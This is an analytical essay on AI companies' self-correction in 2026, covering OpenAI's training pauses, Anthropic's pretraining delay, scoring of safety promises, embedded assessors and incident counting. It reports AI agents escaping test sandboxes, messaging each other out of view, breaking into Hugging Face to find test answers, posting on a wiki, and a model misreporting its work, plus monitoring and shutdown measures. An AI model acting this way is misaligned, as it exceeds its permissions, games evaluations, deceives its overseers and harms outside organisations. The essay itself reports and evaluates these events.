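The cancellation followed two months of other pauses. On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on its upcoming model Astra because it could not "rule out" that the model had critical cyberattack abilities, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Eleven days later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this evidence, which it called preliminary, and the break-in at Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had by then paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. In late September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

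On 23 October OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had built offline environments for training and testing, and had set its strongest models to look for ways out of them. The models found some, including new routes to the internet and escapes from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program contained. OpenAI then explained how it was resuming training with stronger defences.

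This is fairly good evidence of self-correction. OpenAI identified a fault in how it contained its models, stopped valuable work for about a month and changed something specific. However, the break-in at Hugging Face was public and embarrassing, so a company whose board never challenged Altman would probably have had to respond too.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra may be weaker evidence, though it looks more dramatic. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided, but had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

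Both are safety problems, but they are also defects that customers would notice. A business that uses an agent to manage its accounts doesn't want one that misreports what it did, so OpenAI might have cancelled the model for commercial reasons alone. The August slowdown is different, because a model that is very good at breaking into computers mainly endangers people other than the customer, and many customers would have liked the extra ability. A company has less commercial reason to hold back when the danger falls on outsiders, so its restraint is better evidence that it cares about the risk.

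The cancellation also cost OpenAI less than it might seem. Beaumont called it a delay, while Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. The difference matters less than usual because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so it probably lost a month or two of sales from a better product.

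Even so, the researchers' objections stopped a launch, which partly answers the critics of July's reorganisation. Outsiders don't know whether any senior executive resisted, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, had any part in the decision.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 applied to an earlier stage, pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Delaying pretraining means that even the company's own staff get the model later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It therefore moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The time was mainly for improving the model's alignment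 and protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay. He had already called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up.

Amodei (2026) also announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic will pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

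One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to their next stage of training, in which case a gap before the next run would be normal. Another reader replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause, and a third that Anthropic would be throwing away its reputation for very little gain. These are fair points, but they rely on staff knowing the schedule and being willing to talk. The embedded assessors Anthropic has let in could check more directly by looking for a plan, dated before the decision, to start a run in November.

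Even if the delay is real, it may do little to postpone danger. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated its effect with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, about 5 to 7% of the six-week delay, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

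The likely reason is that Anthropic's other research continues. By January its researchers will have found better methods, so the later run should produce a better model than the November one would have, and much of the lost ground is recovered. Waiting periods do more because they apply again with every new model and slow the process by which each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence:

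| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the postponement | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One delay of six weeks to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| A 14-day wait with every new model | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| A 60-day wait with every new model | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for waits of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

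The waiting-period figures assume that companies keep to the waiting periods throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised to do. The two sets of estimates use the same model, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

### What a small effect does to a costly signal

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, this overstates what Anthropic gave up, because research continues during the delay. That research keeps the delay's effect on dangerous capabilities small and protects most of Anthropic's technical lead. The company still has to wait longer for income from its next model, which is a real cost. An observer who would have judged a six-week halt to all research four times as likely at a careful company as at a careless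 one might reasonably judge this delay only twice as likely.

Defenders can answer that days of postponement are the wrong measure. Anthropic wanted to make one model better aligned and harder to steal, and six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived just as soon. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on what the security staff achieve in those weeks, which Lifland's estimate doesn't cover and outsiders can't yet see.

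Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in it. If competitors matched the delay, its effect could be much larger than anything Anthropic achieves alone. On the day of his announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the two companies' calls together. But OpenAI had been pausing its own training since August, so it can hardly have got the idea of pausing from Anthropic.

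Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones, but he disagrees with Amodei about how much is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, Anthropic could be sincere and still do far too little.

Anthropic's record is also a reason for caution. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that are hard to see from outside. Circumstances clearly forced the withdrawal in June. The November delay looks more voluntary, though Amodei was also asking for laws that would let the government block dangerous training runs.

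The delay is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifice to reduce risk, and very weak evidence that the risk has fallen. It is almost no evidence about whether anyone at Anthropic could have imposed a delay against Amodei's wishes, because he supported this one. Outsiders should be able to learn more by early 2027. If Anthropic starts the run after publishing what it changed, and its embedded assessors confirm the changes, the six-week delay will be stronger evidence than it is now. If it starts in January without explaining how the model or its security met the higher standard, it will be more plausible that the gap was part of the normal schedule, as sceptics suspect.

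## Promises kept, broken and rewritten

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research, and in a year or so outsiders may be able to tell whether it kept that promise. Promises are useful evidence because the company chose the standard itself and can't easily call it unfair. But critics tend to remember the promises a company broke, while the company tends to remember the ones it kept, so scoring them fairly requires setting the rules in advance.

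### How to keep score

The scorer picks a cut-off date and lists every safety promise the company made before it, including those in executives' posts and testimony. To judge an upheaval, the cut-off should fall before the upheaval, because new leaders can promise things they already intend to do. Next to each promise the scorer writes what would count as keeping it and by when, if possible before finding out what happened. Each promise that has fallen due then gets one of four marks:

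- **Kept:** the company did what the test requires, on time.
- **Broken:** the company didn't.
- **Untestable:** the wording is too vague, or the company keeps the necessary facts secret.
- **Rewritten:** the company changed or withdrew the promise before anyone could hold it to the original.

The percentage of promises kept depends heavily on which promises are counted. Suppose a company made 40 promises. It kept 14, broke 6 and rewrote 8, and the other 12 can't be tested. It kept 70% of the promises with a clear result (14 of 20) but only 35% of all its promises (14 of 40). A press officer who lists only ten promises, nine of them kept, can truthfully claim 90%. It is best to publish all four counts.

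Vague promises can inflate a company's score because almost anything fulfils them. If the same company had also made ten promises to "invest in safety", a lenient scorer would mark all ten as kept, raising the company's rate from 70% to 80% (24 of 30). A strict scorer would exclude them as untestable, and the rate would stay at 70%.

A tally of kept and broken promises depends as much on the test for whether a promise was kept as on which promises are listed. In November 2023 OpenAI's new directors promised an independent review of the crisis. They hired an outside law firm, which kept the promise unless a review must also produce findings that later directors can read.

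### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and pledged that over four years the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date." *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received 1 to 2%.

People often shorten the pledge in a way that changes it. For example, *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* (Harvey, 2026) describes it as 20% of the company's computing power. That amount would grow whenever OpenAI bought more chips, whereas the original pledge was a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity then and 200 by the following spring. The team would be owed 40 units under the shortened version and 20 under the original. If the reported 1 to 2% refers to the larger total, the team had 2 to 4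 units, far less than either version required.

OpenAI has a better defence in the words "over four years". The pledge set no yearly amounts, so the company could have delivered little at first and the rest by July 2027. But it dissolved the team after ten months. It could now keep the pledge only by counting alignment research done elsewhere in the company, and outsiders could check that only if it published figures.

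The fairest mark is "broken", with a note that the evidence comes from journalists' sources rather than accounting records. Jan Leike's complaint that his team struggled for computing power supports this mark, though he and *The New Yorker*'s sources may have been describing the same shortage.

It is harder to tell whether the November crisis contributed to the team's shortage of computing power. The old board was in office when OpenAI made the pledge, and the team may already have been short in October 2023, a month before the crisis. Monthly records of the team's computing allocation from July 2023 to May 2024 would show whether it fell after the directors left.

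### Access like an employee's

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with ongoing access inside an AI company, similar to an employee's. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

OpenAI's later plans were more modest. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, ten days after Altman's promise, the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 29 September six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.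 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
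- Transluce is to study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is to analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

A reasonable test of Altman's promise is whether an assessor can do four things that an ordinary researcher can do, or that an independent one needs to do:

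| Test | OpenAI's terms | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Read what researchers read | Source code, training data and unreleased models as each project needs them, but no internal Slack messages | Partly |
| Talk freely to staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance | No |
| Stay on | Four months for Apollo's team of six, six weeks for Transluce | Not yet |
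| Publish unwelcome conclusions | Yes, but OpenAI can remove confidential information | Mostly |

The details about Slack and staff come from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

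Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. As a safeguard, Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise set out in advance the conditions its staff would work under.

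For now, a scorer should mark the promise "not kept". Altman gave no deadline, so the scorer should set one, perhaps a year, and make a final decision in September 2027. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers whose letter had asked OpenAI to keep the promise, has already concluded that it was "an awkward overpromise" which the company wants to drop quietly.

Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, but thinks it plausibly meets the White House accord, which OpenAI cited when it announced the assessors. The accord asked companies only to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Someone who counted the accord but missed Altman's post would therefore give OpenAI a perfect score. Companies can improve their records this way, by making a second, easier promise and reporting on that one.

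Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The six-person team has company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

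METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, but a company would also want to withhold such information for purely commercial reasons.

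Readers of METR's assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement. This is still much better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and describe what was missing. Anthropic has so far kept to the terms of its promise of access.

Access also does little good if nobody acts on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. A future scorer could count how many of the assessors' recommendations each company adopted, and how many it adopted before the next release.

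### Promises that companies rewrite

A company that expects to break a promise can change it first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares successive versions of several safety frameworks and finds some striking changes.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic explained the change at length, arguing mainly that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the least careful ones to set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The previous version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In that case the company would also acknowledge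 the danger and press the US government to regulate.

The argument is serious, but it was just as available when Anthropic first made the promise, since the company had competitors then too. A promise to stop alone is valuable mainly because it applies even when others carry on. Anthropic dropped the promise but still delayed its own pretraining nine months later. Because the company was no longer bound to stop, the delay is somewhat better evidence of what its leaders want than a required one would have been. But it gives outsiders less assurance, because they can no longer point to a rule specifying when Anthropic must stop again.

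Other companies explained their changes less. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. It then released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published in August, had neither the specific thresholds nor the commitment to outside testing. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed the company to consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors when deciding whether to release a model.

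A reviewer who marks a promise "rewritten" should also record whether the company gave reasons, whether the old promise was about to constrain it, and what it may now do that it couldn't before. xAI's change looks worst on these points, although the thresholds were only in a draft. Anthropic did well to give reasons, but an outsider can't judge its timing without knowing how close it was to a required pause in February 2026.

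OpenAI has rewritten promises too. Its first Preparedness Framework, published a month after the November crisis, included a team effort to identify new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues found no real equivalent in the later version. An observer might take this as a sign that safety became a lower priority after the old board left.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they neared certain danger thresholds. Of the four, only OpenAI had gone through a boardroom crisis in 2023, so competition explains the shared change better than OpenAI's new directors do.

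### Three attempts at a systematic score

Researchers have scored AI companies' promises and safety practices in several ways, with very different results:

| Scoring | What it measures | Evidence | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether companies showed publicly that they kept eight promises to the White House | Companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 | 83% | 80% |
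| Stelling and colleagues | What safety frameworks commit companies to | The text of the frameworks | 33% | 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice in general, as experts judge it | Public material and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | C | C+ |

The first comes closest to the ledger above. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53%, and Apple's was the lowest at 13%.

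The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the highest possible average is 20.8%, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators.) Secrecy may explain part of this result, since publishing details of a company's defences could help thieves.

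Some points were too easy to earn. Companies could get full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio even if they made none. Anthropic, whose models then produced only text, got all four points for this. Excluding those points lowers its score from 24 of 30 (80%) to 20 of 26 (77%). Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something contradictory. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

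OpenAI could therefore have scored 83% even if it broke its pledge on computing power. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, so *The New Yorker*'s figure couldn't have affected the score even if it had appeared in time. OpenAI failed five indicators, including the one on whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection passed that one, and Inflection scored 37% overall.

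Stelling and colleagues applied a much stricter standard. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to an impossible standard. OpenAI scored 90% on the criterion covering its board's power to reverse decisions on safety. All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference, which makes the terms METR and Apollo negotiated in 2026 look like real progress.

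However, these scores measure what a company's policy says, not what the company does, so a company with bad habits would outscore a better-behaved one if its policy were longer. xAI, for example, promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document usually used to share them. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

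The Future of Life Institute relies more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. They chose their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, though it also invites the companies to supply evidence. All nine did badly on existential safety, meaning plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that area, a D+.

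We can't determine the effect of the 2023 crisis from any of these scorings. Wang and colleagues scored only once, thirteen months after the crisis, and Stelling and colleagues studied frameworks that companies wrote later. The Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024, a year after the crisis, so it has no grade from before it.

OpenAI's grade in the index fell from C+ to C between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, while Anthropic's stayed at C+. But OpenAI's average of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+, so one slightly more generous expert could have prevented the fall. The July edition's evidence also ended before OpenAI reorganised its safety teams that month and before Anthropic's troubles that autumn. The next edition could show whether grades changed after those events, provided the institute keeps its experts and criteria much the same.

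### Announced but never carried out

Decoupling means adopting a policy without carrying it out. The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac found it in ordinary companies in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), which followed 570 of the largest American corporations over about two decades. Investors liked plans that tied a chief executive's pay to long-term results, so companies adopted them. Many then made little or no use of the plans, especially where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been doing badly.

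In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), Westphal and Zajac studied why some companies announce share buybacks but don't carry them out. Announcing a plan to buy back its own shares usually pleases a company's shareholders, but doesn't oblige it to buy any. Companies were more likely to leave a programme unexecuted if top executives had more power over the board, if they had previously adopted policies without implementing them, or if they had ties to other companies that had done so. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), Westphal and Zajac found that share prices tended to rise when companies announced new incentive plans, even at companies that didn't go on to use them.

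Broken promises at OpenAI after 2023 would count against self-correction, but they would do little to distinguish capture from a reshuffle if executives' power over the board encourages decoupling.

Westphal and Zajac could measure decoupling by comparing what companies announced with what they spent, because companies have to report their buybacks and executives' pay. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the 20% pledge. They could if OpenAI published a quarterly figure for the computing power it used on safety research, and an auditor checked what it counted as safety. A company may also drop a plan it sincerely meant to carry out. It may abandon a buyback because its share price has risen, or a line of AI safety research because it didn't work. What the company does with the money or the chips afterwards should show whether the plan was sincere.

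### When a promise becomes a duty

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's findings as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had created a durable alternative. By then, two states had passed laws that fill part of the gap.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish its justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish frameworks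 and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

A company's actions reveal less about it once the law requires them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a law a careful company would publish its framework 90% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time. Publication would be three times as likely at the careful company. If the law raises these figures to 99% and 90%, publication is only 1.1 times as likely there, so it is hardly evidence of care. The public may still be better off, because the careless company is now much more likely to publish.

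SB 53 could also weaken promises. A company that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to write "may" where it once wrote "will". Some companies may separate their legally enforceable promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Scorers should mark legal duties separately and look for promises that go beyond them. Neither state requires OpenAI to give outsiders the access an employee has, so whether it keeps Altman's promise of September 2026 will depend much more on what its leaders want than on the law.

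## Incidents and measured model behaviour

Incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm or does something nobody authorised, seem to be the most direct evidence of whether an upheaval made AI safer, because they are instances of how models actually behave. A company can keep its promises, publish its reports on time and still lose control of a model, and a new committee may never affect a model's behaviour. Few companies would invent an incident.

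Outsiders can only count reported incidents, and that count depends on how hard people look as well as on how many incidents there are.

### How reports can rise while incidents fall

Suppose a company discloses every incident it detects. In one year it has ten incidents and detects 20% of them, so the public hears of two. The company then improves both its models and its monitoring, and the next year it has six incidents and detects 80% of them, so the public hears of about five (6 × 0.8 = 4.8). Incidents have fallen by 40% but reports have more than doubled, and anyone who compares only the public reports will think the company has become more dangerous.

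Dividing the number of reported incidents by the share detected gives the true number (2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 and 4.8 ÷ 0.8 = 6). Nobody knows that share, because it depends on incidents that nobody noticed. A company can estimate it by staging harmless fake incidents and counting how many its monitoring catches, or by searching the same records twice with different methods.

A company can also detect an incident and not disclose it. If the company in the example disclosed only half of what it detected in the second year, the public would hear of two or three incidents, and the two years would look much the same.

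Differences in disclosure can also distort comparisons between companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and none from Google. Anthropic probably describes its models' misbehaviour in more detail, so these counts are poor evidence of how often each company's models misbehave. Databases built from news articles also mix incidents with other events. In OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development*, an automated monitor classed a petition by more than 1,100 AI workers as a "hazard", though it found no report of new harm.

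Incident counts should also be corrected for how much people use the models. If a company's agents cause four incidents in a million tasks one year and eight in four million the next, the rate has halved even though the count has doubled.

The other adjustment is for capability. A weak model may cause few incidents only because it is unable to cause more, so it is fairer to count attempts, including failed ones. Suppose one model tries to leave its test environment 20 times and succeeds once, while its successor tries ten times and succeeds five times. Incidents have risen fivefold although the newer model tries half as often. Capability can change this quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test on the hardest simulated company network of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), while GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

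Correcting for use and capability helps in judging whether a company became more careful, but it can hide a growing danger. Eight break-ins harm more people than four, however many tasks the agents completed. A company's leaders also decide how capable its models become and how widely it sells them, and a board is supposed to oversee those decisions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found a way online, left one another messages in a shared internal system and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The break-in did not raise their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had an answer by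 then but wrongly believed it wouldn't count.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The agents broke in on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. An alert at OpenAI led its security staff to investigate on 19 July, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) told the public about its models' involvement on 21 July.

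The disclosure came quickly, two days after the alert, but an internal team had seen an agent using the message system, and agents reaching the internet, in late May, about eight weeks before the disclosure. This information didn't reach the people who needed it. When the agents' activity knocked out the shared system in early July, the leaders handling the problem didn't know what the messages meant. OpenAI's staff removed stolen credentials and finished rebuilding the system on 8 July, and the agents were back online the same day.

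A board can do something about this kind of failure, because it concerns who has to tell whom and who can stop a test. OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety teams in July can't explain the failure, since the first warnings came in May and June. But it could still affect whether the next warning reaches the right person.

OpenAI then began requiring automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When the monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, and a new kind of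 incident would be harder to catch. METR later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), and OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

### The wiki and the senator's letter

On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. This may well have been true, but readers could not tell from it what less severe activity, if any, OpenAI had found.

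On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying that it was "past time" to define one.

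Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman on 9 September, noting the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI knew about the wiki by June and cut off the agents' access (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). If they are right, OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for more than two months, including the weeks when it was explaining the Hugging Face incident to the public.

Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment, and whether OpenAI had limited what METR could see. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. The last two answers would help most in judging OpenAI's governance, because they could show whether the committee had any influence when it mattered. He set a deadline of 24 September.

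OpenAI's public statements answered only part of this. In July the company said it was briefing the committee regularly, but it did not say when the committee first heard of the problem. On 10 September a spokesman responded to two other senators by pointing to the company's "extensive investigation" and detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI also told two House Democrats in a letter that its engineers were working on automated shutdown, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). But Representative Casar's office, in a letter of its own, called the company's reply of 31 August insufficient because OpenAI had not released the agents' logs. Logs matter for an independent judgement, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends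 that developers keep them and give them to investigators on request.

On 25 September, the day after Blumenthal's deadline, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, but said they had seen only public information. MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) adds that the company had recently published its promised framework and six reports of worrying behaviour. Also on 25 September, Transluce, which OpenAI later took on as an embedded assessor, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. In October, Altman said that more disclosures would follow, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

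The new framework is a real change, but OpenAI adopted it after outsiders had exposed the wiki. If OpenAI publicly discloses its next incidents before outside researchers find them, that will be better evidence of self-correction.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began a review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day. It notified its evaluation partner and the three affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

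In each case, Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Claude then attacked real organisations while looking for a piece of hidden information. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

A plot of incidents by month of disclosure would show a sudden spike in July 2026. Much of that spike would be due to one company's disclosure prompting others to search for incidents.

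Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four serious incidents now known. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found some it had overlooked, which contained the fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, though both searches may have missed other incidents.

These figures also show how much a rate depends on its denominator. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search caused the first three incidents, a rate of one in about 23,500. Dividing the seven runs involved in all four incidents by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives one in about 69 million. The lower rate doesn't show that Claude became safer in the few weeks between. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts in the wider search showed signs of internet access, and in most of the others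 Claude probably had no chance to attack anyone. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which it could have done so.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. This correction made Anthropic's product look worse, so it is better evidence of honesty than the original disclosure. It also shows a drawback of judging companies only by how quickly they report incidents, since the July account was partly wrong.

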